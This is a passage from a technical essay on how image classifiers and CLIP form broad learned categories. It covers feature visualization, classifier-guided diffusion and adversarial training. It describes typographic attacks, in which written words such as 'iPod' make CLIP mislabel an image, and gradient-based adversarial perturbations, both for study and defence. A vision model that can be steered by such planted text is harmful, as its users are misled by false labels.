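Geirhos and colleagues compared how visualizations and photographs activate each layer of an unmodified GoogLeNet. They measured the correlation between the activations for two images and scaled it so that 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. Visualizations of a class scored around 0 against photographs of that class through the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations for a visualization of a cat were therefore about as similar to those for a photograph of a cat as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would be.

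The researchers conclude that visualizations do not explain how the network processes photographs. That seems right for the class images they tested, and it fits the view that a category can have several unrelated kinds of member. It is less clear that the finding is evidence against the visualizations being members of the category. A pencil sketch of a cat might also activate the early layers quite differently from a photograph, and people would still accept it as a cat. Repeating the measurement on sketches and cartoons would show how unusual the optimized images are.

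Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can learn from a unit's maximum activation. Suppose the activation runs from 0 to 1, and someone knows which images produce the highest and lowest values. Guessing 0.5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 0.5. No rule can guarantee a smaller error, even for someone who knows that the function is a neural network, because for any rule there is a network with the same two extreme images on which the rule is wrong by at least 0.5 for some input. Better guarantees require very strong assumptions, such as that the function is a straight line in a single variable.

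The theorem concerns the worst case, and people in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues did far better than chance with optimized images. But the theorem still matters for breadth, because the highest-scoring image for "paperclip" doesn't show how much an image can differ from it and still score well, or how many other kinds of image score almost as high.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualizations for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes a good example of such exploration, a map made by collecting activations from a million ImageNet photographs, grouping similar ones, and visualizing the average of each group. The map suggested that adding a picture of a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale could make GoogLeNet label it a great white shark, presumably because red stitching on white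 resembles a shark's mouth. A test on an actual image confirmed this case of breadth. Such a map covers only combinations of activity that occur in the sampled photographs, so it misses any others that an unrestricted search might find.

### Matching photographs instead of maximizing

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) produces much clearer pictures. It looks for an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of reference photographs, such as a random selection from a class, rather than an image that maximizes an activation. For each channel in a few chosen layers, the method sorts the activations over all positions in the new image, does the same for the photographs, and reduces the squared differences between values of equal rank. An image covered in fox ears would have too many high values in any channel that responds to ears, so the method removes the surplus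 ears. For units inside the network, it also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, so that grass does not appear in the picture of a beak just because birds often stand on it.

They measured how often the network under study and CLIP each put the finished images in the intended class. MACO, in the table, is a variant of frequency weighting that gives every frequency the strength it has in a typical photograph. DeepInversion also uses feature statistics but does not work on vision transformers.

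| Images | ResNet-50, own label | ResNet-50, CLIP's label | ViT-L/16, own label | ViT-L/16, CLIP's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency weighting | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 64.8% |

In a user study, 58 participants also rated VITAL's pictures as clearer than those of the other methods, and the descriptions they gave of VITAL's pictures in their own words came closer to the class name.

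The low figures in the first column are striking because frequency weighting maximizes the logit of the intended class. In most of these images, another class evidently had a higher logit, so many standard class visualizations fall outside the learned category they are supposed to illustrate. Görgün and colleagues suspect that irrelevant features in those images cause the misclassification.

VITAL's pictures look like the class partly because photographs of the class supplied the target. A zebra made this way shows what photographs of zebras have in common inside the network, so it is closer to a typical zebra than to the best example of one. It does not show that the network would reject a striped sofa as a zebra. Unlike VITAL's pictures, the metamers of Feather and colleagues that matched a photograph almost perfectly at a single late stage looked like noise to people. Görgün and colleagues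 found that matching the first and last blocks of a ResNet-50 was enough for good pictures. The early block probably makes much of the difference, since it still responds to the textures and edges that people rely on, and metamers from early stages are fairly recognisable too.

### One unit for photographs, drawings and names

Some of the breadth in these pictures is what people want, though most of it so far has looked like a fault. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units in CLIP that each respond to one subject in very different forms. One responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of him, and to an image of the word "spider". A comparable unit in GoogLeNet responds to photographs of faces, but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

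CLIP's unit therefore responds to images that have very different pixels but that most people would agree are about the same subject. Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of 50 units in the last convolutional layer of one CLIP model to be interpretable. Another 18% responded to a mixture of things that made sense separately, and the remaining 6% were unclear.

How broad such a unit is depends on the activation threshold. Goh and colleagues hand-labelled about 650 images, chosen across a wide range of activations, for a unit that responds to Donald Trump. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images concerned him. At lower levels, the unit also responded to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. The researchers compare this to a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak. The natural images that activated the unit most strongly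 were thus good examples of the concept, but the measurement covers only images that people had made, so it doesn't establish what an optimizer would find at higher activations. The researchers also had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models, for reasons they could not identify.

### An apple with a label

The same breadth makes the model vulnerable to what researchers call typographic attacks, in which text added to an image changes how the model labels it. Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, and the model labelled it "iPod" with 95.5% confidence and "meerkat" with 0.2%. The news site The Decoder described a demonstration in which the model also labelled an apple as an iPod when a handwritten note with the word "iPod" was attached. According to OpenAI, which developed CLIP, one unit responds both to piggy banks and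 to the string "$$$", and adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog can make the model classify it as a piggy bank.

Unlike with fooling images, anyone can see what causes these errors. They also make sense given CLIP's training. CLIP learned to match images with captions from the internet, and a caption for a photograph of an apple with a note on it could easily mention the note. The score becomes wrong when someone uses it to identify the object. The learned category for "iPod" then contains iPods, drawings of iPods and anything with the right word attached. The same breadth explains the unwanted words in Fort and Whitaker's pictures.

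Not all associations of this kind are harmless. OpenAI also reported a unit that links the Middle East with terrorism.

Later models still have this problem. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models on which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average. It also describes work that traced the effect to particular attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of an image in a transformer. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified such heads in five versions of CLIP and suppressed them. Accuracy improved by up to 46.9% on images with misleading text and fell by at most 1% on general images. These results suggest that engineers can remove some kinds of breadth selectively, since a few heads account for so much of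 the effect. The model would presumably also become worse at recognising a subject from its written name.

### Text and directions

Language models are harder to study this way because an optimizer can adjust a pixel's brightness slightly, but a search for strongly activating text has to replace whole words or tokens. Goh and colleagues ran a text search on CLIP's units. For a unit that responds to surprised faces and to slang such as "OMG!", the search found similar expressions of shock. Fort and Whitaker suggest that their approach might extend to language, but they have not tried it.

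Changing a unit's activity gives stronger evidence of its role in a model than finding inputs that activate it. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) examines language models that were trained only on text and then connected to an image encoder. It reports units in these models that respond to particular image content. When the researchers altered the activity of these units, the corresponding concepts disappeared from the models' image captions, so the units influenced what the captions mentioned.

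Researchers often look for a concept in a direction, a weighted combination of many units, instead of in one unit. They train a simple classifier, or probe, to distinguish activations for images with the concept from activations for images without it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed that a good score on this task proves little. They trained probes on a ResNet-50 for 148 concepts. For a concept such as "horse", they collected images without a horse that the probe wrongly accepted, then trained another probe with those images as its only examples of "horse". Probes trained this way, without any pictures of the concept itself, averaged 74% accuracy on the real concepts, compared with 81% for the normal probes and 50% for guessing.

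The two probes' directions were also quite similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, so the normal probes probably relied heavily on things that accompany a concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that probes on language models have the same weakness. A direction that is active whenever a text mentions paperclips may represent office supplies in general.

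## What classifier-guided image generation shows

A feature visualization depends heavily on its image prior, and the strongest priors are generators trained on photographs. Classifier-guided generation uses such a generator to keep images natural while the gradient of a classifier's score pushes them towards a chosen class. The results therefore come from the part of the learned category that lies near natural images.

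Most of this work uses diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in many small steps. To train one, engineers mix each photograph $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\; \varepsilon$$

The step number $t$ sets the noise level, with $\alpha_t$ falling from 1 for the clean photograph to 0 for pure noise. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image $x_t$ and $t$. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network's prediction gives a bell curve of slightly less noisy images, with centre $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$, and the program draws the next image at random from it. After a few hundred steps, the noise is gone. The procedure draws samples rather than maximizing anything, so kinds of image common in the training photographs come up often.

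### Adding the classifier's gradient

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, built on earlier proposals to make classifier guidance a practical method. At each step they worked out which small change to the noisy image would most increase the classifier's log-probability for the wanted class $y$, and they moved the centre of the bell curve in that direction:

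$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + \beta\, \Sigma\, \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t),\; \Sigma\big)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance. The formula comes from reweighting the generator's options in favour of those the classifier rates more probable. Across a narrow bell curve of variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's log-probability is close to a straight line with slope $g$. Multiplying the bell curve by $e^{\beta g x}$ moves its centre by $\beta \sigma^2 g$ and leaves its width unchanged.

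Over a whole run, guidance aims at a tilted distribution:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often the unguided generator produces the image $x$, and $s(x)$ is the image's score, in this case the log-probability. When $\beta$ is 0, the generator's output is unchanged. When $\beta$ is 1, each extra point of score multiplies an image's frequency by $e$, about 2.7. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the output narrows to the highest-scoring images the generator can produce.

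### A generator that makes paperclips

Suppose the office supply firm guides a general image generator with its paperclip network. One in a thousand of the generator's images shows a paperclip, and these score 10. One in a hundred shows an odd natural object, such as a wire earring, that scores 4. Unnatural patterns of the kind that fool classifiers score 30, but the generator makes them only once in a trillion images. Everything else scores 0. The tilted distribution then contains these shares:

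| Kind of image | Share without guidance | Score | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 0.001 | 10 | 12% | 70% | 64% | 4% |
| Odd natural objects | 0.01 | 4 | 6% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Unnatural patterns | $10^{-12}$ | 30 | 0% | 1% | 31% | 96% |
| Everything else | about 0.989 | 0 | 82% | 23% | 3% | 0% |

At a strength of 1, for example, paperclips have a weight of $0.001 \times e^{10}$, about 22, and unnatural patterns have a weight of $10^{-12} \times e^{30}$, about 10.7. The two are equal when

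$$\beta = \frac{\ln(0.001 / 10^{-12})}{30 - 10} \approx 1.04$$

Paperclips are the most common kind of image only at guidance strengths between about 0.69 and 1.04. The network's category and the unnatural patterns' score of 30 are the same at every strength, so guidance strength alone determines which kind of image is most common.

The kind of score also matters. A logit or a unit's activation can keep rising, as in this example, but a log-probability can't exceed 0. If the network gives the label "paperclip" a probability of 90% on photographs of paperclips and almost 100% on unnatural patterns, each unit of guidance strength multiplies the patterns' probability relative to the photographs by only about 1.11. Patterns a billion times rarer than the photographs would need a strength of nearly 200 to become equally likely. This may partly explain why Dhariwal and Nichol could increase their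 guidance tenfold without getting adversarial examples.

### The closest distribution for a given score

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) ask which distribution of images stays closest to natural images while having an average score of at least $m$. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ over images drawn from $q$, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If natural images average less than $m$, the answer is the tilted distribution $q_\beta$ whose average score is exactly $m$, which makes tilting a natural choice.

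The proof is short. Let $Z$ be the constant that makes the tilted probabilities add up to one. For any other distribution $q$,

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z$$

The first term on the right is never negative, and the average score $\mathbb{E}_q[s]$ is at least $m$. The divergence is therefore at least $\beta m - \log Z$, and only $q_\beta$ reaches that value.

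Zhou and colleagues use this to compare other ways of showing what a unit responds to. One way is to select all natural images that score above a threshold. The resulting set is never closer to natural images than the tilted distribution with the same average score, and many of its members may barely pass the threshold. Activation maximization corresponds to an unlimited $\beta$, with a hand-designed penalty in place of $p$. It produces a single image that can be very unlike a typical one.

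The closest distribution in this sense can still include unrecognisable images. Suppose the office supply firm asks for an average score of 10. A set consisting only of paperclips would meet the target with a KL divergence of 6.9. The tilted distribution meets it with a divergence of 6.7, but about 6% of its images are unnatural patterns. A few images that score 30 raise the average enough for the distribution to include more ordinary images that score nothing, which lowers the divergence overall.

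### Guidance towards features inside DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on DINOv3, an image network that learns without labels. DINOv3 has no class scores, so they used the activations of individual features to guide a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. They found these features with a variant of the sparse autoencoder. They compared the results with those of MACO, the optimization method that gives each frequency its typical strength, and of DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce images that activate the feature.

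Four people rated how clearly sets of four images shared a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. For each of 100 randomly chosen features, they saw one set per method without knowing which method had made it. Guided generation averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, although all three methods activated the features to a similar degree. Two AI models gave similar ratings to the guided images. The people's ratings differed considerably, and one person rated MACO almost as highly as guided generation (2.77 against 2.90). The ratings don't show whether the concept people named is what activates the feature in photographs.

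A feature's apparent meaning can change with the strength of guidance. For one feature, images generated at low activations had green surfaces and line markings, as on a tennis court, while those at higher activations consistently contained a tennis ball in more varied surroundings.

In another test, the researchers used CLIP to guide images towards a caption about a great white shark while holding one feature's activation at roughly 16 to 18. The images changed markedly as they came to match the caption better, but the feature's activation stayed about the same. The researchers present this as a warning against mixing two kinds of guidance. It is also evidence of breadth, because very different images can activate the same feature about equally.

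Stronger guidance moved the samples away from the generator's normal output. For one feature, a standard measure of the distance between sets of images was 0.32 for two unguided sets, and rose to 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7 when guidance raised the average activation to about 6, 10 and 16. Some of that distance is expected, since any set of images of the same thing differs from a random selection. The researchers matched the activations to those of the four most activating ImageNet photographs and switched the guidance off whenever an activation passed a cap, so they didn't test the higher activations at which unnatural patterns would be expected to dominate.

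### Strengths of 1 and 10

In 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol ran experiments on ImageNet with two generators, one without class labels and one given the class to draw. They evaluated the images with FID, a distance between generated and real images in the feature space of an Inception network, where lower is better. They also reported precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real photographs in a feature space, and recall, the share of real photographs that lie close to generated ones. Both differ from the human-judged measures described earlier.

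| Generator | Guidance strength | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | none | 26.2 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 33.0 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 12.0 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With labels | none | 10.9 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With labels | 1 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 10 | 9.1 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Strong guidance made the images better but less varied. With the labelled generator, the lower guidance strength gave the best FID, because FID also gets worse when images are less varied.

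The result at strength 1 without labels is the most informative about the classifier. The score here is a log-probability, so the tilted distribution is $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of natural images of the class. Strength 1 would therefore be enough if the generator, classifier and sampler were perfect. Dhariwal and Nichol found that the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but the images didn't look like that class. For example, samples guided towards "Pembroke Welsh corgi" were not convincing corgis. At strength 10, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images looked like the intended class.

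A reliable classifier should be right about half of the images to which it gives 50%. Here the classifier gave about 50% to images that a person would reject, even though they came from a generator of natural-looking pictures. This is evidence that the learned concepts are broad even close to natural images, where fooling images usually provide little evidence. It isn't clear how much of the mismatch comes from the classifier, because the generator and the step-by-step approximation also introduce errors, and the researchers didn't report how many images were affected.

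Raising the strength helps because it reduces the relative weight of images to which the classifier assigns only a moderate probability. At strength 1, an image with a probability of 99% gets about twice the weight of an image with 50%. At strength 10, it gets $(0.99/0.5)^{10}$ times the weight, which is more than 900.

### Classifiers that can read noise

An ordinary classifier isn't trained on the half-finished images of a diffusion run. When $\alpha_t$ is 0.01, the picture has only a tenth of its normal contrast and the noise is almost at full strength. Ordinary training does nothing to make the classifier's gradient meaningful on such images, or on other inputs far from the training data. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained their classifier on photographs with the same noise that the generator had to remove. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, note that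 a ready-made classifier generally can't replace it.

Zhou and colleagues avoid the special training by using the generator to estimate the finished image from the noisy one. They compute the feature's activation on that estimate and pass the gradient back to the noisy image. Their experiments therefore test DINOv3 unmodified, whereas Dhariwal and Nichol tested a classifier trained specially for guidance.

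Noise training doesn't fully solve the problem. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, cite a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its training loss or accuracy. Guidance follows these gradients, but training checks only the classifier's values, and a small change in a function's values can greatly change its slope. For example, adding $0.001 \sin(10{,}000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10.

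They trained a robust classifier instead. They added noise to each training photograph, searched for a small perturbation that made the classifier answer wrongly, stopping as soon as they found one, and trained the classifier to give the right answer anyway. They then guided the same labelled generator separately with this classifier and with Dhariwal and Nichol's, using the best guidance strength for each. On ImageNet images of 128 by 128 pixels, the robust classifier raised precision from 0.78 to 0.82 and improved FID from 2.97 to 2.85, but lowered recall from 0.59 to 0.56.

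People also compared 200 pairs of images, each pair made from the same random start and for the same class. Excluding answers of no preference, the majority preferred the image guided by the robust classifier in 61.5% of pairs and the one guided by the ordinary classifier in 31.5%. Of all individual answers, 40.4% favored the robust classifier's image, 32.4% favored the ordinary classifier's, and the rest expressed no preference. The gain is modest, probably because the generator was already given the class.

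Kawar and colleagues also cite a proof that guidance at strengths other than 1 doesn't generally correspond to a valid probability distribution. Reweighting noisy images by a power of the class probability is different from reweighting clean images and then adding noise, so successive steps aren't quite consistent with each other. Real samples therefore only approximate the target, which is the tilted distribution.

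### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans raised a further doubt about classifier guidance. Guidance moves an image along a classifier's gradient, which is also how adversarial examples are made, and the usual measures of image quality rely on classifiers too. Guided images might therefore score better partly because they fool the classifiers used in those measures.

Their alternative, classifier-free guidance, later became the standard method. They train one diffusion model that normally receives the class label, but they withhold the label at random for some training images. The model can then predict the noise $\epsilon$ in an image $x$ with or without a label $c$. During generation, they exaggerate the difference between the two predictions:

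$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1 + w)\,\epsilon(x, c) - w\,\epsilon(x)$$

If the model predicts 0.3 for a pixel when given the label "paperclip" and 0.2 without it, a strength $w$ of 2 gives 0.5. The trade-off between quality and variety was similar to that of classifier guidance, so classifier guidance probably doesn't work only by fooling the measures.

The formula resembles guidance by an implied classifier, $p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)/p(x)$. But Ho and Salimans point out that the two predictions come from an unconstrained network, so in general their difference is not the gradient of any classifier. A convincing paperclip from such an image generator shows that the generator has learned what pictures of paperclips look like, but it doesn't test which images a separate paperclip classifier would accept.

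Guidance can still exaggerate a class. Ho and Salimans calculated the exact effect of classifier guidance in a two-dimensional example with three classes. As the guidance grew stronger, each class's samples moved away from the other classes and gathered in a smaller region where the classifier was most confident. So strongly guided samples are easy to tell from other classes, but not necessarily typical of their own.

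### How much the generator contributes

Classifier guidance can produce a good image of a paperclip even if the classifier responds only to a double bend in a wire. The guidance will favour pictures with such a bend, and the generator will add the metallic shine, the shadow and the desk because they accompanied such bends in its training photographs.

Guided images are also weak evidence that fooling images don't exist. If a better network in the worked example gave the unnatural patterns a score of 0 instead of 30, the share of paperclips at a strength of 0.8 would still be between 70% and 71%. Two networks could therefore treat unnatural images very differently and still produce almost the same guided images. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior of natural images may hide unnatural inputs that matter to the model.

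Good guided images support the claim that, among the images a generator makes fairly often, those with high scores mostly belong to the class. This goes somewhat further than test accuracy, because the images are new and the classifier's gradient helped shape them. Fort and Whitaker used no trained generator when they produced the volcano and the winter street with CLIP, so those images are better evidence of how much a network itself has learned about a scene.

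### A generator that has never seen the class

If the generator contributes so much, guidance should work poorly when the generator has not been trained on images of the class. In an online debate about AI goals, one commenter predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces could hardly be guided to produce good faces. The commenter expected attempts to be very fiddly at best, and the faces to look nightmarish. The commenter argued that guidance gives natural results by giving up some of the score to make the image more typical, and that faces require giving up little because they are common in ordinary photographs.

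The formula for the tilted distribution supports part of this. If $p(x)$ is zero, $q(x)$ is zero at any strength. With paperclips removed from the worked example, odd natural objects never make up more than about 21% of the samples, and unnatural patterns dominate as the strength rises. Even if the generator did produce some paperclips, they would not be the most common kind of image at any strength if they made up fewer than about one in 10,000 of its images.

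These thresholds depend on invented numbers, and a real generator may give some probability to things absent from its training images. One trained without human faces might assemble them from animal faces, skin and hair. Kawar and colleagues say an advantage of classifier guidance is that engineers can define more classes later without retraining the generator. They don't say whether this includes classes missing from the generator's training images.

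No published experiment appears to have tested the prediction. In the nearest one, which tested the reverse case, Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet generator with one trained only on 70,000 faces and guided it towards the same general DINOv3 features. One automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another hardly changed (6.78 to 6.74). This shows that a narrow generator can make the images worse, but not whether guidance can produce a recognisable object that the generator has never seen. A direct test would train two generators on the same photographs, but with all faces and drawings of faces removed from one set. The same classifier would guide both generators at a range of strengths, and people would say what they saw in the images.

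## Whether adversarial training brings the category closer to human perception

Classifier guidance produces good pictures partly because the generator makes them look natural. If a classifier's own category were closer to what people see, following its gradient should produce recognisable objects without a generator. Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs perturbed to fool it, can bring the category closer to human perception.

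### Training against the worst nearby image

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed adversarial training as one problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss on an image $x$ with label $y$, and $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations, such as those that change no pixel value by more than 8/255. In the inner part, the attacker finds the allowed change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible, and in the outer part, the engineer chooses weights that keep this largest loss small. Without the maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

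Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent. The program starts from a random point within the allowed range, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and resets any value that has left the range to the nearest allowed one. After several such steps, it trains the network on the perturbed image in the ordinary way, then makes new perturbations against the updated network.

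Suppose the office supply firm's network separates paperclips from staples by the visible bend in the wire and by a faint regularity in the brightness of neighbouring pixels. On a typical photograph of a paperclip, the bend adds 4 to the logit gap, through weights whose absolute values total 20. The regularity adds 3, through many weights whose absolute values total 600. An attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 0.01 can lower the gap by up to 0.01 times these totals, or 0.2 for the bend and 6 for the regularity. In the worst case, the bend still contributes 3.8, while the regularity contributes −3. Adversarial training therefore discourages use of the regularity, although ordinary training encourages use of both features.

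The method depends on the search finding something close to the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The final losses were all similar, although this can't rule out rare perturbations that gradients don't lead to. Resisting attacks took larger networks than classifying unaltered images did. When an attacker could change the test images within the set limit, their best networks still correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 images. This share is called robust accuracy, and a measured value is only an upper bound because a better attack might lower it.

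The remaining errors also looked different. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that the digit network's accuracy collapsed only when the total size of the change reached about 4, and that by then the search was making changes that made sense to people. It removed part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or the middle left of an 8 to make a 3. The images still contained some meaningless pixel patterns.

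### Pictures from a classifier alone

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a standard ResNet-50 adversarially and then used only its class scores to make pictures. For a class $y$ they drew a starting image $x_0$ and searched nearby for the image with the lowest loss for that class:

$$x = \arg\min_{\lVert x' - x_0 \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x', y)$$

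The results on ImageNet were varied and easy to recognise, and the researchers showed randomly chosen examples instead of the best ones. The same network filled in missing parts of photographs and turned hand-drawn sketches of animals into more realistic pictures. Maximizing a single internal activation within a marked region added grass or sky there. An ordinary classifier needs a strong image prior to produce results like these. The robust classifier labeled only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so the quality of its pictures didn't come from high accuracy.

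The starting images do give the method a weak prior. Santurkar and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the photographs of each class and drew $x_0$ from it. An image drawn this way has the typical colours of the class, varying together across the picture as they do in the photographs, but no distinct object. The search then had to stay within a set distance of this image. The classifier therefore supplied the object, but the search did not have to start from random noise.

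The researchers compared the robust classifier's pictures with those of BigGAN, a dedicated image generator. The robust classifier did better on the Inception Score (259 against 233), which rewards pictures that an Inception network classifies confidently and into many different classes. It did much worse on FID (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). The researchers suggest that their pictures get a high Inception Score because they are essentially adversarial examples that transfer to the Inception network. Part of the apparent quality may therefore come from breadth that the two networks share.

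Robust training also doesn't ensure that a category depends on the object. The researchers trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras, then altered a photograph of a horse to maximize the zebra score. With one classifier, this added stripes to the horse. Another, trained to resist a different kind of perturbation, relied on the background instead. Carter and colleagues had found the same reliance on background in ordinary networks.

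### Why the gradient follows natural images

Natural images vary in far fewer ways than pixels allow, so researchers often picture them as a thin curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all images. At any photograph, the gradient of a network's score has one part along this surface and one part that points away from it. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that the gradients of robust networks form recognisable pictures because the second part is much smaller, which means these networks are relatively insensitive to changes that lead away from natural images.

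Their argument is easiest to follow for a simple kind of robust training that penalizes the squared length of the gradient. The two parts are at right angles, so the penalty splits in two:

$$L + \lambda \lVert \nabla f \rVert^2 = \big(L + \lambda \lVert \nabla_{\text{on}} f \rVert^2\big) + \lambda \lVert \nabla_{\text{off}} f \rVert^2$$

Without some slope along the surface of natural images, the network couldn't distinguish a photograph of a paperclip from one of a staple, so shrinking that slope too far raises the classification loss $L$. The slope away from the surface doesn't improve accuracy on photographs, so training can shrink it without reducing that accuracy. If the gradient has a length of 3 along the surface and 10 away from it, only 8% of its squared length lies along the surface, and a search that follows the gradient soon moves away from natural images. Reducing the 10 to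 1 raises the share to 90%.

To test this, Srinivas and colleagues estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and rebuilds them. They then added small random changes along the surface or away from it. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were more sensitive to changes away from the surface. As they strengthened the robust training, this sensitivity fell steadily, while sensitivity along the surface at first stayed about the same. The networks' gradients also became more like those of a diffusion model, which point towards more typical images of the class. This would also help explain why Kawar and colleagues got better pictures from a diffusion model by guiding it with a robust classifier.

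With even stronger robust training, the networks also lost sensitivity along the surface. Their accuracy then dropped steeply, and their gradients became less natural again. More robustness therefore doesn't always bring a network closer to human perception, which fits Tramèr and colleagues' finding that classifiers can ignore changes that matter to people.

Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous proof that robust training must work this way. They also used an automatic measure, which compares activations in AlexNet, to judge how natural the gradients looked. The more important limitation for the question of breadth is that their argument concerns gradients at or near natural images. It gives no reason to expect that a search starting from static would reach the surface where natural images lie.

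### Starting from static

Adversarial training directly constrains a network only within a small distance of its training images. If each value in a CIFAR-10 image may change by up to 8/255, the allowed images around all 50,000 training photographs fill less than one part in $10^{3600}$ of image space. One could object that the category might be as broad as before everywhere else.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, provide the best evidence on this. For 18 CIFAR-10 networks they started from random static and raised the score of a class until the network gave it a probability of 90%. They did this many times for each class and then measured in how many directions the finished images varied:

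$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along the $j$-th independent direction. If images vary equally in 250 directions and not at all in the rest, $d$ is 250. Real photographs of one class have a $d$ of about 10. The images that an ordinary network with no resistance to attacks confidently assigned to a class had a $d$ of about 3,060 (the maximum is 3,072). For the most robust networks, $d$ was about 250. The squared distance from the static to the nearest confident image the search found also rose, from almost zero for the ordinary network to about 600 for the most robust ones. The average squared distance between two images of random static is 512.

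Static is very far from any photograph, so training on small changes to photographs evidently also changed how the networks respond to very different images. Nothing guarantees this effect, so the objection is partly right, but it would be a mistake to conclude that there is no effect.

The dimensions need careful interpretation, however. With an ordinary network, the search barely changes the static it starts from, so the finished images keep nearly all of the static's variety. A large $d$ and a short distance then largely measure the same thing. Robust networks also typically give a correctly classified photograph a probability of only 60% to 70%, so a 90% threshold selects an extreme part of their categories, and most of the images people would accept may fall below it.

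Even so, 250 is far more than 10, and most images from the robust networks looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, only the classes with the lowest dimensions gave recognisable pictures, such as a horse ($d = 140$), a dog ($d = 133$) and a deer ($d = 80$). In a network with 43% robust accuracy, every class gave noise. On ImageNet, the robust networks' images began to show textures and parts of objects.

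Santurkar and colleagues found whole objects with the same basic search. The most likely reason is that they started from the class's colours instead of static. Their networks and image sizes also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But a robust classifier's category seems to contain both good pictures and noise, as CLIP's does, and its recognisable pictures are somewhat easier to reach than an ordinary network's. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argued that adversarial training only treats symptoms by making a network rely less on certain features. The fall from 3,060 to 250 suggests that it does more than that, though the remaining noise partly supports the commenter's view.

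### The highest robust accuracy so far

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether more computing power would make adversarially trained networks fully robust. They trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificially generated CIFAR-10 images, and fitted formulas that predict how well a network will resist attacks. They used these formulas to choose an efficient combination of network size and amount of data. The resulting network reached 73.71% accuracy against changes of 8/255 made by AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which was about three percentage points above the previous record. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 93.68%.

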